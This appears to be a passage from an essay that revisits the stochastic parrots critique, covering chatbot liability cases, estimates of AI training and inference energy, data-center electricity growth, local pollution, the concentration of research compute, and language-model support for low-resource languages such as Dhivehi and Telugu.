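"No one is accountable" is already too strong as a description of the law. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The judge in Schwartz's case held the lawyers responsible. Both decisions put the responsibility on whoever had presented the text as their own. They don't settle who is responsible when someone asks ChatGPT a question at home and acts on the answer. In the Raine case, OpenAI's defense is that the user is responsible, and the courts must now decide whether a company can shift responsibility this way when it has trained its product to sound like someone who cares.

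## What ever-larger models cost in energy, money and access

A chatbot's electricity use can affect people who have never typed a prompt. Bender and colleagues put this concern first in their 2021 paper. Their main figure was 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for developing one translation model, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. A month after they presented the paper, a team made up mostly of Google researchers reported that the real figure was about 3 tonnes. Their evidence looked weak after that, but the worry itself looks more reasonable now because data centers' electricity use has grown so much.

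### How 3 tonnes became 284

The estimate came from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. Google had reported that its automated search for the best design took 979 million training steps. A full-size translation model of the ordinary design needed 84 hours on eight graphics chips for 300,000 steps. At that rate, the search would have taken about 274,000 hours. The eight chips and their host computer drew roughly 1.5 kilowatts, and Strubell and colleagues multiplied by 1.58 to allow for cooling and other overhead:

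274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kWh

At the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that makes 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes. To save time and money, Google had tested candidate designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best ones, whereas Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size models throughout. Their estimate was 18.7 times too high for an organization with average equipment, and 88 times too high for Google, which used more efficient chips and data centers.

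Jeff Dean, one of Patterson's co-authors, had complained during the dispute over the parrots paper that it ignored newer work on efficiency. The team had an interest in a low number, but it also had measurements that nobody outside Google could have made. Patterson and colleagues recommended, as Bender and colleagues had, that researchers publish their energy use so that others don't have to guess.

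They also estimated emissions for GPT-3, which the parrots paper had not done. The table lists some of their estimates, along with Meta's own figure for a later model. All of these figures are totals before any deduction for clean energy purchases.

| Model trained | Parameters | Emissions from training |
|---|---|---|
| T5 (2019) | 11 billion | 47 tonnes |
| Switch Transformer (2020) | 1.5 trillion | 72 tonnes |
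| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 552 tonnes |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 8,930 tonnes |

Training GPT-3 therefore emitted almost twice as much as the search was mistakenly estimated to emit. Parameter counts are a poor guide to emissions, though. The Switch Transformer had nearly nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but caused about an eighth of the emissions, largely because it uses only a tiny fraction of its parameters for each word. This supports Goldberg's complaint that the parrots paper blamed size for problems that have other causes.

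Google's researchers were too optimistic about future training emissions. Their follow-up paper, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), described how better designs, chips and locations had cut the emissions of one training task 65-fold. Companies made such savings and then trained far bigger models. Even so, 8,930 tonnes is about what 1,800 average people emit in a year, which is very little for a product that millions use.

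### What one prompt uses

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, about what a television uses in nine seconds. The figure includes cooling, idle machines and the ordinary processors that support the AI chips. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centers gave 0.10 Wh.

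Google calculated this median in an unusual way. It ranked its models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt, so a small number of very demanding tasks could use a great deal of electricity without changing the result. Google also reported that the median had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies a starting point of about 8 Wh. Some of that drop may have come from switching most users to a smaller model. The carbon figure of 0.03 grams is even more flattering because it counts Google's clean energy purchases. Without them, the part due to electricity would be nearly four times as large.

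Other estimates for short text prompts are similar. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, found a median of 0.31 Wh. Epoch AI estimated that a free chatbot's reply uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. An early, widely repeated estimate of 3 Wh now looks much too high for such prompts.

The Microsoft study estimated that long reasoning and agent tasks use more than ten times as much energy as an ordinary query. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated his own use from records of his programming sessions, taking Anthropic's prices as a rough guide to the energy each kind of token requires. Couch, a heavy user, put his daily use at the equivalent of 4,400 typical queries, or about one run of a dishwasher, according to Willison (2026). That figure is a guess based on other guesses,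 but it shows that the median prompt is a poor guide to the energy used by someone who runs agents all day.

### What all the data centers use

In 2021 Patterson and colleagues wrote that the "long-feared explosion" in data centers' energy use had not happened. According to a study they cited, global use had risen by only 6% since 2010, while computing capacity had grown by 550%. Efficiency has kept improving since then, but demand has grown faster.

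The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reported that use rose 17% to 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 950 TWh by 2030, around 3% of world demand. The agency's later *World Energy Outlook 2026* raised that projection to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

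AI accounts for only part of this. Slides for the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) show electricity use tripling by 2030 in data centers built for AI and growing by 40% in the rest. If A is what the AI centers used in 2025, then:

3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950

This gives about 170 TWh for specialized AI data centers, a little over a third of the total, rising to about 510 TWh, or more than half, in 2030. The split is rough because AI also runs in ordinary data centers, and the specialized ones handle much besides language models.

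Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* pointed out that these totals are hard to reconcile with the tiny figures given per prompt. In July 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the average query used 0.34 Wh. At that rate, ChatGPT's prompts would use about 0.3 TWh a year, less than 0.2% of what the AI centers used. Even if the true figure per query were ten times higher, they would account for less than 2%. Most of the electricity must go to other things, such as training, experiments, video, agents, other companies' services and the systems that choose advertisements.

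Bender and colleagues' example greatly overstated the emissions from developing one model, and most individual uses of a chatbot take almost no energy. But they were right about the industry's total energy demand, which is now large enough to worry energy planners and is growing mainly because of AI.

Data centers still produce a modest share of the world's emissions. The IEA expects them to emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, twice as much as now but only about 2% of emissions from generating electricity. The local effects can be much larger. Data centers accounted for around half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to Razzouk's *Global 2025 power demand rose as EV, data centers grew, IEA says* (2026). The IEA has tracked 93 sites built for AI, whose capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years. When finished, they could need 50 gigawatts,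 or more than half a gigawatt each on average. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* compares that total with Great Britain's demand.

### Who lives with the consequences?

Bender and colleagues argued that environmental harm first reaches people with little power, in rich and poor countries alike. By 2030, natural gas is expected to supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centers in the United States, and coal about half of the electricity for those in China, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. The resulting emissions will add to the sea-level rise that threatens the Maldives, but much less than emissions from the rest of the economy will.

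A more direct example comes from southwest Memphis, where xAI began running gas turbines for its Colossus data center in 2024, near mostly Black neighborhoods with a long history of industrial pollution. The company had no air permits for the turbines and held that temporary ones didn't need them. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025, after months of protest. People dispute how much the turbines have harmed anyone's health, but the choice of site fits the pattern the critics described.

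Higher electricity bills are a less certain harm. TechRadar reports that the IEA found no consistent link between data centers and electricity prices. Prices could still rise where a utility has to build new lines and power stations and spreads the cost over all its customers.

### Training models or running them?

Bender and colleagues remarked that the cost of running a model "might greatly outweigh that of training in the long run". According to Patterson and colleagues, Nvidia and Amazon had already claimed in 2019 that running models made up 80% to 90% of the work, though both companies were selling chips designed for that purpose.

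The remark is plainly right for one popular model, which has used more energy answering prompts than it took to train. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. The early estimate for its successor, GPT-3.5, was 3 Wh per reply, so about 430 million replies would use as much energy as that training. By 2025, ChatGPT was receiving several times that many prompts every day.

It is less clear whether training or running models uses more energy across a whole company, because developers keep training new models and run many experiments that never become products. Google reported that running models took about three-fifths of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which only about $2 billion went to serving users. Most of the rest paid for research and experiments, with only a small part going to the final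 training of released models. Spending is only a rough guide to energy use, however. Post-training also blurs the distinction between training and running a model, since a reasoning model learns by generating enormous numbers of answers, which takes the same kind of computing as serving users.

### Who can still do the research?

In 2019, Strubell and colleagues were troubled that a slightly better translation score cost $150,000. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* the IEA expected that spending to rise another 75% in 2026. Much of the money goes to data centers, and it helped pay for the gains in ability since GPT-4.

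Strubell and colleagues warned of a "rich get richer" cycle in research and proposed that governments fund shared computers for universities. The hardware for one project they studied, about 58 graphics chips, would have cost $145,000, roughly half the price of renting the same computing power from a cloud company. In January 2024 the American government opened a pilot of such a scheme, the National AI Research Resource. Companies donated part of the computing.

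By then universities had largely stopped building the biggest models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, so most of the change came before the parrots paper. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues showed that a university group with four modern graphics chips could train a model with a billion parameters in 18 days, while OpenAI had used 10,000 chips to train GPT-3.

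The warning has held up less well for people who want to study or use a model that already exists. Companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download some of their models, and researchers have used them for much of the work on memorization and world models described earlier. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Stanford's AI Index reported that the cost of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard test also fell, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

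Academics who depend on downloadable models can study only what a company chooses to release, which usually excludes the training data. To settle several disputes between the critics and their opponents, researchers would need to train a model differently and compare the results, which these academics can seldom do. DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. People in the industry considered this remarkably cheap, but few university departments could afford it.

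### Dhivehi, Welsh and Telugu

Bender and colleagues used the Maldives example to raise the question of who benefits from large models as well as who is harmed, because nobody was building such models for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. They said the same of Sudanese Arabic, and cited a finding that over 90% of the world's languages, used by more than a billion people, had little or no support from language technology.

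In May 2022 Google Translate added Dhivehi and 23 other languages. Google said that its system had learned to translate them without any translated examples, by training on text in each language alone. This is awkward for the critics because it is close to the result that Bender and Koller admitted would seem to count against them. It is also awkward because it came from a large model trained on many languages at once, which could apply what it learned from widely written languages to those with little text. The parrots paper itself cited an early sign of this, a multilingual version of BERT that had done better on four such languages than models trained on each one separately with comparable data. Sudanese Arabic, however, was missing from Meta's translation system of July 2022, which covered 200 languages, including Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic.

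General chatbots improved too. OpenAI had a standard exam-style test machine-translated into 26 languages and reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did better in 24 of them, including Welsh and Swahili, than GPT-3.5 did in English. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English but 62% in Telugu, which has more than 80 million native speakers. In 2024 David Adelani and colleagues tested a range of models on more than a dozen African languages and found that the models did much worse in those languages than in English or French.

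Speakers of these languages may also pay more for the same answer. Companies charge by the token, and the programs that divide text into tokens were designed mainly around English. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The next year, OpenAI's GPT-4o reduced the number of tokens needed for a sample of Telugu by a factor of 3.5.

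Bender and colleagues wrote that marginalized communities were the "least likely to benefit" from large models, and in relative terms that still seems right. They did not anticipate how much a model trained mostly on English could help speakers of a language with little text. Dhivehi speakers in 2021 had almost no translation software, and a smaller English model would not have given them any better.
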